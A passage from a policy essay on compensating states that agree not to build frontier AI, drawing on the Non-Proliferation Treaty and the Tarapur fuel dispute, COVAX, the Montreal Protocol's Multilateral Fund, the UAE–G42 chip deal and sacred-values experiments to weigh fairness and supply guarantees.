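so it loses one point for every two that the threat takes off its fallback. The threat costs the state five points even though the builders never carry it out and both sides then divide the gain with perfect equality. It also makes the package of 113 look far more generous than it did before.

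The calculation assumes that the builders would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, but they would lose customers. If they lost c points by excluding the state, the joint gain from avoiding exclusion would be 30 + c, and an equal split would bring the state to 115 + c/2. If c were ten, the state would be back at 120 and the threat would achieve nothing. Building states could therefore gain a good deal by threatening Paraguay and much less by threatening a large market such as India.

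Philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a weak position matters. Hillel Steiner thinks that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, which lets one side gain more and the other less than they otherwise would. On his view, the five points are exploitation if the threat is unjust, whoever made it. Goodin thinks it is wrong to press an advantage over vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. Someone can profit from an injustice without exploiting its victim. If an arsonist burns down my house and a builder charges me the normal price for a new one, the builder has not wronged me. Similarly, a supplier that sells to Kenya at the price it charges everyone else does not exploit Kenya merely because colonial rule helped make the country poor.

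### Signing for people not yet born

A government that signs a treaty binds its successors, and its right to speak even for the people alive at the time is sometimes doubtful. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape a treaty on the ground that its own law did not allow the signatory to conclude it, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule. A treaty could therefore be valid even if the president who signed away the right to build took the revenue for personal use.

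Even an honest government's agreement may bind people who were not alive to accept it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that no generation should bind the next for longer than that. Madison answered that some debts are mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that people who enjoy what the dead have built can fairly inherit part of the cost.

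Madison's reply is persuasive for a ban that really prevents a catastrophe, since people born later have even more to lose from the catastrophe than those who sign. It is less persuasive if the signatories enjoy the benefits and their grandchildren bear the restriction. The earlier estimate put a poor country's option to build at about $480 million today, based on a 5% chance of gaining $20 billion in fifteen years. A government that accepted this sum and spent it before the next election would leave nothing to the people who might have used the option. If it invested the money at 5% a year, the fund would reach about $1 billion in fifteen years, which is 5% of $20 billion. Those people would then receive the payment, though they still would not have consented to the exchange.

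### Giving up a freedom for good

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. Mill valued people's freedom, so he normally wanted their voluntary choices respected. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice, so Mill thought concern for his freedom was no longer a reason to hold him to the contract.

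A state that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up one choice and keeps the rest, like someone who sells a house. Nobody thinks house sales should be void because they are permanent. Mill's argument would apply only if a state without its own AI could no longer decide much else for itself, which is a matter of degree. A country with good open models on its own machines would be far from that point, while one whose courts, schools and army all ran on a service that a foreign government could withdraw would be much closer.

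The law has a similar limit. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not exempt themselves even by agreement. Some members of the International Law Commission suggested treaties that violate the equality of states or the principle of self-determination as possible examples of void treaties, but the Commission decided not to list any. A treaty placing a people permanently under another's government would presumably be void, but a treaty limiting the size of training runs almost certainly would not.

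Mill also doubted that any promise, except perhaps one about money, should be wholly irrevocable. The case against a permanent promise is in one respect stronger for a people than for Mill's slave, who sells only himself. A generation that renounces AI permanently decides for everyone who comes after it, when nobody knows how much they will lose as a result. This is a reason to let states withdraw later, but it doesn't justify forbidding them to sign.

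### When an offer of money makes things worse

Some experiments suggest that adding money to a deal can make people less willing to accept it when the deal involves something they regard as sacred, although economists generally assume the opposite. The study closest to the case of AI concerns Iran's nuclear programme, another advanced technology that foreign governments wanted a state to limit.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Respondents counted as holding a sacred value if they said Iran should not stop its programme, however great the benefits of stopping. This was 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group.

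The researchers then picked one of three imaginary deals at random for each person and described it. In the basic version, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the UN. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added new sanctions if Iran refused. People rated from one to six how much they would approve of the deal and how angry Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

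Among the people for whom nuclear energy was sacred, adding money or sanctions to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they predicted. Neither made a difference to the other 86%. The researchers analysed money and sanctions together because their effects were similar. The result remained after they accounted for how misleading people thought the deal was, so suspicion did not explain it.

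The evidence is only suggestive. The fall in approval was only just statistically significant on a test for a change in one direction only, though the rise in predicted anger was clearer. The respondents were 83% male and mostly graduates, and only 56% lived in Iran. The researchers found no such effect for nuclear weapons, but only 75 people in that experiment held a sacred value, and a direct comparison did not establish that the effect differed between the two programmes.

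Respondents were more inclined to say that Iran needed nuclear energy to be treated with respect than that it needed nuclear weapons for this. Iran's nuclear programme was quite recent, unlike a holy city or an ancestral homeland, and the country's leaders had spent years describing it as a right that nobody could take away. People who held the programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. If a government spoke of national AI in the same way, some of its citizens might come to feel similarly about it.

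Ginges, Atran and colleagues had reported a similar effect in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required people to give up something many of them held sacred. Some people considered the deal alone, some with a material benefit added, and others with a symbolic concession by the other side. Begley, in *When nukes become sacred*, reports that more Palestinians said they would resort to violence to keep their claim to Jerusalem when the deal included money. Symbolic concessions reduced support for violence.

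The replications all come from Atran, Ginges, Medin and their collaborators. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) had already found that money increased disapproval among some Iranians, but according to Begley, that study had only 72 participants and did not distinguish nuclear energy from weapons. A summary by Atran, which the Library of Social Science (2016) reposted, lists similar results among Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. An independent team would have to find the effect before anyone could be confident of its size. The participants were also reacting to imaginary deals, not voting on real ones.

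Even if the effect is real, it does not show that money is an unfair price for the right to build, since people can hold sacred something they have no right to, and 14% of a population cannot veto what the rest want. But it would suggest that building states might make an agreement harder to reach by presenting it as a purchase. In both sets of experiments, people found deals more acceptable when the other side also gave something up and no money changed hands. A promise by the building states to limit their own training runs might therefore do more to win consent than a larger dividend.

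### What the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates has already accepted restrictions in return for American AI technology, although not a ban on building. Since 2023 the United States had required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf, partly because it feared that the chips would reach China. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed to sell its Chinese investments and remove its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

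In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved selling G42 chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then among the most advanced available.

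No one threatened force, so the arrangement would easily pass the Vienna Convention's test. It is harder to say whether the United States made an offer or a threat. If the baseline is a world in which American companies sold freely to the Gulf, the Emirates had to bargain for the removal of an obstacle the American government had created. In that respect they were like Zimmerman's islander. But the United States had a security reason for creating the obstacle, and the Emirates had no evident right to buy the chips.

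The Emirates was also far from desperate. It had money, cheap energy and the option of turning to Chinese suppliers, which American officials were anxious to prevent. It got a very large project for its concessions and kept developing its own Falcon models. Its agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that its government thought the terms worthwhile, but weaker evidence of what Emiratis thought, because the country's rulers do not have to win elections.

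The case shows that a rich state will give up some of its freedom to choose partners in exchange for the means to develop AI. Giving up AI development in exchange for finished systems is close to the opposite trade, so the case is not evidence that such a state would accept it. Kenya and Paraguay would not get comparable terms, since neither could finance data centres in Texas.

Even these concessions did not make the Emirates' access to American AI secure, because the June 2026 cutoff applied there as it did everywhere else.

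## What have earlier exchanges of this kind delivered?

Governments have traded restraint for benefits before, and they have also promised to share scarce technology with countries that lacked it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept a claim to help with civil nuclear technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the COVAX programme promised to supply vaccines to countries that could not make or buy enough. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, richer countries paid poorer ones to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. None of these closely matches a ban on building AI, and COVAX involved no ban at all, but the same tests apply to each.

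| | Nuclear technology | Covid-19 vaccines | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was promised? | The "fullest possible exchange" of civil technology, with no amounts | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | The agreed extra costs of changing over |
| What arrived? | A great deal for some states, little for others | Less than half on time | Most of the money pledged |
| Did supply stop? | Yes, at Tarapur in India | Yes, when India halted exports | Not in any comparable way |
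| Did the restriction bind everyone? | No, five states may keep nuclear weapons | Nobody was forbidden to make vaccines | Yes, rich states first |

### A ban on bombs and a right to reactors

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them. Under Article III, these states must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty exempts the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Article VI commits them to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

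Article IV contains most of what states without nuclear weapons get in return for forgoing them. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the ban on weapons. All parties must also help one another do so by exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). Article IV does not specify how much equipment a state should get, from whom or at what price.

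The treaty also does not mention uranium enrichment or reprocessing, the most disputed technologies. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can also be used in a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, some states wanted the treaty to recognise a right to both technologies and have kept asking for it since.

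The benefits have been very uneven. South Korea bought its first reactors from American and Canadian companies and now exports its own. But only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations, and the only one in Africa is in South Africa. Far more countries have received smaller forms of help from the IAEA, such as radiotherapy equipment and training in the use of radiation to control insect pests. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024) counted 146 states that had taken part in this technical cooperation, 35 of them among the least developed. The target for the agency's main technical cooperation fund has been a little under €100 million a year, an average of around €700,000 for each of those states.

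Probably no state gave up the bomb for €700,000 a year. Most of the states that signed would not have built one anyway, and many had an ally's protection. They also gained security from their neighbours signing, a benefit Article IV does not mention. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) describes this collective security among the states without nuclear weapons as one of the treaty's foundations. A ban on building AI could offer the same benefit. If frontier AI is dangerous, Kenya is safer when Tanzania and Brazil do not build it, although it is still exposed to the actions of states that do.

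### The fuel for Tarapur

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its dispute with the United States over the Tarapur power station is the best-documented case of a supplier withdrawing nuclear help. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide all the enriched uranium for Tarapur's two American-supplied reactors for thirty years. In return, India promised to use no other supplier's fuel there, accept inspection, keep the fuel out of weapons and not reprocess it without American consent. A State Department fact sheet printed in U.S. Senate hearings (1980) lists these terms.

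In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur, and was most likely made with the help of American heavy water. The Indian government called it a peaceful explosion that broke no promise. Senator John Glenn disagreed, pointing out that the United States had warned India in writing four years before the test not to use American material in nuclear explosives.

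American fuel deliveries continued at first but began to fall behind schedule after 1975, when the United States changed its licensing procedures. Ministers told India's lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1978), that a shipment of 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 was late because Congress was considering a new law on nuclear exports. In January 1978 President Carter told the Indian parliament that the fuel would come. In March he signed the law, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period, it allowed fuel exports to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur but refused to admit them to the facilities it had built for itself.

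By August 1979 Tarapur had almost no fresh fuel left, and its operators had been running the reactors at reduced power to make the fuel last. In May 1980 the American regulator decided it could not license two further shipments, about 38 tons in all. Carter overruled it the next month, and Congress let his decision stand. One shipment arrived, but the other had not been sent by the end of April 1981, and American officials were proposing to end the agreement by mutual consent.

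American officials had disagreed publicly over whether to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel. Glenn and Senator Abraham Ribicoff thought that an exception for India would make it very difficult to refuse anyone else. The State Department replied that a cutoff would free India from its own obligations, including inspection at Tarapur and the American veto over reprocessing. It also feared that a cutoff would strengthen those in India and elsewhere who wanted a complete fuel industry independent of foreign suppliers and inspectors. Other customers might also conclude that the United States was an unreliable supplier.

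In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that American law was America's concern, but that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. He said some supply delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default. Another member put the delays at between 20 and 104 weeks. Rao also assured parliament that Tarapur would keep running whatever happened.

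India and the United States each had some leverage over the other. The used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India maintained that it could do as it liked with this material if the Americans stopped supplying fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified to the Senate, called India's position blackmail. Samar Mukherjee used the same word in the Lok Sabha to describe the American delays.

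France took over the supply, and its first fuel reached India in May 1983. China and later Russia sold India fuel for Tarapur after the original agreement expired. India also developed its own reactors, most of which run on natural uranium and so need no enriched fuel. The United States had responded to the 1974 test by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, and persuading others to restrict their sales too. India nevertheless tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In July 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

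Both governments had a reasonable case. The United States could hardly ignore an explosion made with material it had supplied for peaceful use. But the explosion did not use Tarapur's fuel, and the condition that ended the supply was not in the contract India had signed. A state that accepts an AI agreement would run the same risk, because the supplier's legislature might later add conditions in response to something the state had done outside the agreement.

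India also had two advantages that such a state might lack. First, a reactor uses its fuel over several years, so the operators could make their supply last longer, whereas a model on a foreign server stops working as soon as the supplier withdraws it. Second, India was free to develop its own reactors and to look for another seller once the Americans had failed to deliver. The State Department wanted to keep supplying fuel partly because it feared pushing India towards self-sufficiency, and a ban on building would remove much of that incentive.

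### A bank for uranium

The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough to load one large reactor, at a metal plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The agency's board approved the plan in 2010, and French and Kazakh suppliers delivered the uranium in late 2019. The reserve cost about $150 million, all from voluntary contributions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, and the United States gave almost as much. The European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan gave the rest.

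A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if its supply has failed in exceptional circumstances and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must pay the market price in advance and have an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. The IAEA must also have found no diversion and have no open case against it. The agency's director general can then release the fuel without asking the government that cut off the supply.

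The board also stated that using the bank does not oblige a country to give up enrichment. Many developing countries had suspected that the offer of guaranteed fuel was meant to talk them out of a right they held under Article IV. They accepted a reserve only once it was clear that they would not have to give up anything in return.

No country drew on the bank in its first five years, perhaps because the ordinary market works well or because the bank deters political cutoffs. The bank holds one reactor load, which is very little if a large supplier cuts off several customers at once. It would not have helped India in 1980, because India refused to open all its facilities to inspection. The bank protects states that everyone agrees are behaving well, but suppliers usually cut off states whose behaviour is in dispute. An AI equivalent would have the same problem, and what it stored would go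 out of date faster than uranium.

### Did civil help spread the bomb?

Another reason for suppliers to hesitate is that help with permitted uses may make forbidden ones easier. India used a research reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make its first nuclear explosive. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined whether this was typical, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. The agreements covered reactors, materials, training and know-how. He tested whether countries with more agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme and to eventually get the bomb, allowing for other influences such as their wealth and the threats they faced.

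Countries that received more civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced a military threat. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to start one. He concluded that any nuclear help can contribute to proliferation.

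Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, compared the technical cooperation that countries received from the IAEA from 1972 onwards with whether those countries pursued nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons, even though the IAEA's other main job is to prevent the misuse of nuclear material. Separating fuel-cycle help from other help is useful because a country learns much more about making a bomb from a laboratory that handles plutonium than from a radiotherapy machine.

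Neither study is conclusive. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help, so some of the association may come from weapons ambitions leading to civil help, rather than the reverse. Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can sway the results. Counting agreements also gives a course for ten physicists much the same weight as the sale of a reactor. Miller (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to acquire weapons. He argues that a civil programme makes a country better able to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

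Miller's second effect relies on the dependence that republicans object to. A country that needs imported fuel for its electricity is easier for suppliers to hold to its promise. If that is why civil programmes have been fairly safe, building states have a safety reason, as well as a selfish one, to keep restricted states dependent on them.

For AI, the studies are mainly relevant to technology transfer. This form of compensation best replaces what a restricted state loses, but it is also the one that states building AI have most reason to withhold. The nuclear evidence suggests that their worry about misuse is more than an excuse, though it does not show how large the risk would be.

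### What the 2026 conference said about Article IV

After more than half a century, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still disagree about what Article IV entitles them to. Shortly before they met in New York to review the treaty, Pandey (2026) called this an unresolved dilemma in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear*. The meeting, held from 27 April to 22 May, did not resolve it.

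The United Nations (2026) has published an automatic transcript of one session of the committee on peaceful uses. In it, the British delegate said that the treaty gives no separate right to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, because the right in Article IV depends on compliance with the ban on weapons. The Iranian delegate replied to his country's critics that the right is unconditional and that the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far above what an ordinary power station needs. Some Iranians in the opinion experiments regarded this right as sacred.

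Other delegates disagreed about export controls. China wanted governments to remove excessive restrictions on nuclear trade. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful use should require justification under the treaty and regular review by all the parties. It also complained that technical cooperation often lacks money or comes with conditions attached. Canada, Norway and Japan answered that export controls build the trust that makes nuclear trade possible. At an earlier preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations (2024), a group of states had called limits on nuclear exports to developing countries inconsistent with the treaty.

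The conference adopted no conclusions on Article IV or anything else. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, not Article IV. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text to a decision.

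States without nuclear weapons had complaints about disarmament too. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final version dropped the statement that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), blames the lack of progress on the five states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously and on the war with Iran. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), thinks it is a mistake to take comfort in the treaty still working from day to day, because its authority depends on states continuing to accept it.

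The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted, with 191 parties and only nine states that have nuclear weapons today, so an unequal agreement with vague benefits can survive for a long time. But the inequality was supposed to be temporary, and the states that benefit from it have had little reason to end it. Restricted states should expect the same of an AI agreement that is described as provisional but lets the builders decide when to revise it.

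The nuclear comparison makes a ban on AI look better than it is in one important respect. A state that signs the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives up a weapon but keeps its right to civil nuclear technology. It can also make electricity from coal, gas, wind or sunlight if its reactors lack fuel. The civil and dangerous uses of frontier AI are harder to separate, because the same model may help design a drug, run a tax office and attack a power grid. A ban on building it takes away the civil technology too, so compensation that was barely enough in the nuclear case would be too little for AI.

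### Two billion doses

COVAX promised to deliver two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, set it up in 2020 to buy vaccines in bulk. Richer members would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer countries and territories.

By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million vaccine doses, about 45% of its two billion target. At two doses each, that was enough for 450 million people, in a group of poorer countries with nearly four billion inhabitants. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. At the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

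Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had the money to compete, and they got most of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, which was producing the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In late March 2021, as infections rose steeply at home, the Indian government held back exports. COVAX expected delays to 90 million doses due in March and April. Exports to COVAX did not resume until late November.

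Few people would condemn India for this. At the worst of the wave in May, it was officially recording about 4,000 deaths a day, and the real number was certainly higher. But African countries that had planned vaccination campaigns around Indian doses still had to suspend those campaigns. India was not unusual in putting itself first, and suppliers did so even when they had no quarrel with their customers. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's approval, blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia, a rich and friendly country.

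Many of the doses that did arrive came late in the year and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they could not use them in time. An annual total counts a dose delivered in December the same as one delivered in March, even though the March dose might have saved someone during the summer wave. A promise of AI access could fail in the same way if the supplier provided a cyber-defence model only after attackers had been using a better one for six months.

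When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and its organisers estimated that it had prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones. People in those countries were far better off than they would have been without any scheme, but they did badly compared with what COVAX had promised or with an equal share of the early supply. The same differences in baseline would divide builders and restricted states over an AI package.

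### Learning to make vaccines

No treaty prevented Ghana or Bangladesh from making a Covid-19 vaccine, but patents let companies stop others from copying their products. Both countries were also short of factories, trained staff, ingredients and the unpublished knowledge needed to run the process. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products. In June 2022, when vaccine supply already exceeded demand, its members agreed to a much narrower measure that made it easier for developing countries to override vaccine patents for five years.

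Manufacturers also lacked know-how, which for the newest vaccines was probably a bigger obstacle than patents. Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make its vaccine. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. In 2021 the WHO set up a centre in South Africa to develop the method independently and pass it on. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, used published information to reproduce Moderna's vaccine and had made its first laboratory batches by early 2022. The programme then began sharing the technology with about fifteen manufacturers in poorer countries.

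Making a vaccine in a laboratory did not create an industry, because a factory meant for the next pandemic needs sales in the meantime. In 2022 Aspen, a large South African drug company, obtained a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand in Africa, and received no orders. In 2024 Moderna paused its plans for a factory in Kenya because demand had collapsed. The same year, Gavi launched a scheme to pay African manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years, largely to support them while their vaccines cost more than Indian ones.

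Cuba shows how useful existing capacity can be. It is a poor country under an American embargo, but it had been building a biotechnology industry since the 1980s. It stayed out of COVAX and developed its own vaccines, so Cubans did not have to wait for India to lift its export halt. Around 85% of them were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. The WHO has not approved the Cuban vaccines, and most of the evidence for them comes from Cuban researchers, so their quality is less certain than that of the main Western ones.

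The right to make vaccines did very little in 2021 for countries without factories, which supports the view that a ban on building AI would take almost nothing from Paraguay. But the vaccine shortage also led governments to create capacity they had previously thought too expensive, and they could do so because nobody had forbidden it. A state barred from building AI would not have that choice after a similarly bad experience with a supplier.

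In ordinary times, AI should also be much easier to share than vaccines were, because a dose can be used only once, while a model can serve a clinic in Accra without ceasing to serve one in Delhi. But the computers that run the model have limited capacity. If a war or a cyberattack made everyone want computing power at once, a supplier might well reserve its data centres for its own hospitals and army, as India reserved its vaccines for its own population.

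### Paying for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to succeeding by all the tests. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By the 1980s scientists had established that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying it. The 1987 protocol required countries to cut their use of these chemicals and gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to do so.

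China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy their first refrigerators, and they saw no reason to use more expensive chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs entirely and to set up the Multilateral Fund, with contributions from developed countries. The American government had resisted a new fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, and the parties stated expressly in the agreement that it set none. The fund's initial three-year budget was $160 million, to rise by $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

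Article 5 countries, as the protocol calls the developing countries that qualify, receive their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying compared with carrying on as before. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new machinery and will pay $300,000 a year more for chemicals for two years, but will save $400,000 through greater efficiency. The incremental cost is

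2,000,000 + 2 × 300,000 − 400,000 = $2.2 million.

If owners from a developed country hold 30% of the factory, the fund leaves out their share and pays $1.54 million. These figures are invented, but the fund's officials made calculations like this for thousands of projects. A factory could keep making refrigerators, so the payments were means-replacing compensation in Goodin's sense.

The fund also paid companies to stop producing the chemicals. In 1999 it approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to close their CFC production over the following decade. These grants are the nearest precedent for paying a state to give up part of an industry. But they covered only existing businesses, not industries a country might have built later, and the fund would not pay to convert factories set up after July 1995. Under those rules, France could claim some compensation for its AI companies,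 but Paraguay could not claim any for giving up its option to build.

Between 1991 and 2023, donors agreed to new contributions of roughly $4.7 billion, and they set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. About 145 countries qualify for help, so the contributions through 2023 average around $1 million a year for each, although China received far more. Donors have paid most of what they pledged, except mainly Russia and some other former Soviet states. No developing country suddenly lost its funding because of a quarrel with a donor.

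One reason is that developing countries share control of the money. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. It aims for consensus, but if it votes, a decision needs a majority of each group and two-thirds overall. The parties also acknowledged in the protocol that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that cannot comply because it has not received them can notify the other parties, who must decide what to do before anyone starts proceedings against it. India had no comparable protection when the fuel for Tarapur did not arrive.

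Technology transfer was less satisfactory. A few Western companies held the patents on the leading substitutes for CFCs, and Indian manufacturers complained that these companies would not license them on affordable terms. One Indian company eventually developed its own process. The agreement created a market for some of the companies whose governments had promoted it, much as a ban on building AI would for the developers still allowed to build it.

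### One rule for everyone

The restriction on CFCs eventually applied to everyone. Developed countries had to stop producing and using them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions such as asthma inhalers. The parties also set earlier deadlines for developed countries on the chemicals that replaced CFCs, some of which damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

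Besides offering money, the protocol encourages countries to join by banning trade in the controlled chemicals with those that have not, so a country that refused would have lost its foreign suppliers and customers. This resembles the threat of exclusion in some AI proposals, but it is easier to justify because the banned trade is in the dangerous substances themselves.

Payment did not guarantee compliance either. From about 2013 scientists noticed that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it should have. They used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions between 2014 and 2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than a few years earlier. Foam manufacturers had apparently gone back to the banned chemical because it was cheaper. China tightened enforcement, and the emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.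 A secret training run would leave no trace in the atmosphere, so an AI agreement would have to rely much more on inspecting chips and data centres.

The ozone case supports compensation for a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, in which no state may build, but it offers much less support for a two-tier agreement, in which some states may build and others may not. Developed countries gave up CFCs first, and their payments helped poorer countries follow a rule that the donors had already accepted. If the United States had kept its own CFC industry and offered India a share of the profits, India would very probably have refused.

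The costs of phasing out CFCs were also far easier to establish. An engineer could visit a factory, list the machines it needed and add up the invoices. Substitutes for CFCs soon existed, and people with new refrigerators hardly noticed the difference. A state that gives up building frontier AI has no substitute except somebody else's AI, and most of what it loses is what it might have done later. A fund could pay to retrain engineers or convert a data centre at Mistral, but it would have no invoices to add up for an industry that Kenya never had.

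China and India got the $80 million because the agreement would have failed without them. Both could easily make CFCs, and making enough for all their people could have cancelled out the other countries' cuts. Some states might have similar bargaining power over AI, such as France with its developers or Taiwan with its chip factories. Most states could neither build a frontier model nor stop anyone else from building one, and the history of the Multilateral Fund gives them little reason to expect a generous offer unless they negotiate together.

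## Which terms would make the exchange easier to justify?

India had a written contract for Tarapur's fuel but lost the supply after Congress changed American law. A restricted state would want terms that still protect it if a building state changes its mind. It would also want terms that restore some of the skill, influence and standing that a ban takes away. Nearly all of these terms would require the building states to give something up, and several would weaken the ban itself.

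### A guarantee with a penalty

The obvious first request is a promise of uninterrupted access. The supplier's government has to make this promise, because a company cannot keep it if its government forbids it to. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those that governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper addressed to the G7, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) also ask for enforceable guarantees with continuity clauses.

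Suppose the remedy is a payment of P points of income for each year of cutoff. In the invented example used earlier, the state has an income of 113 with access and 90 without it, and would average 110 if it were free to build. If q is the chance of losing access for a given year, its average income is now

113 − (23 − P)q,

and the agreement stops being better than freedom when q exceeds 3/(23 − P). Without a penalty that is 13%. A penalty of ten points raises it to 23%, which is as much as a fallback system that keeps income at 100 would do. With a penalty of 20, the state would be no worse off even if the supplier never restored access. But money that arrives the following spring does not treat this winter's patients.

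The agreement also needs a way to penalize the supplier for breaking its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the United States might trade AI benefits for safety commitments, suggests agreeing on the consequences in advance and placing valuable assets in escrow. If the supplier broke its promise, a third party would give the assets to the restricted state, which would not have to sue a superpower in the superpower's own courts. The third party should hold the assets somewhere the superpower cannot freeze them.

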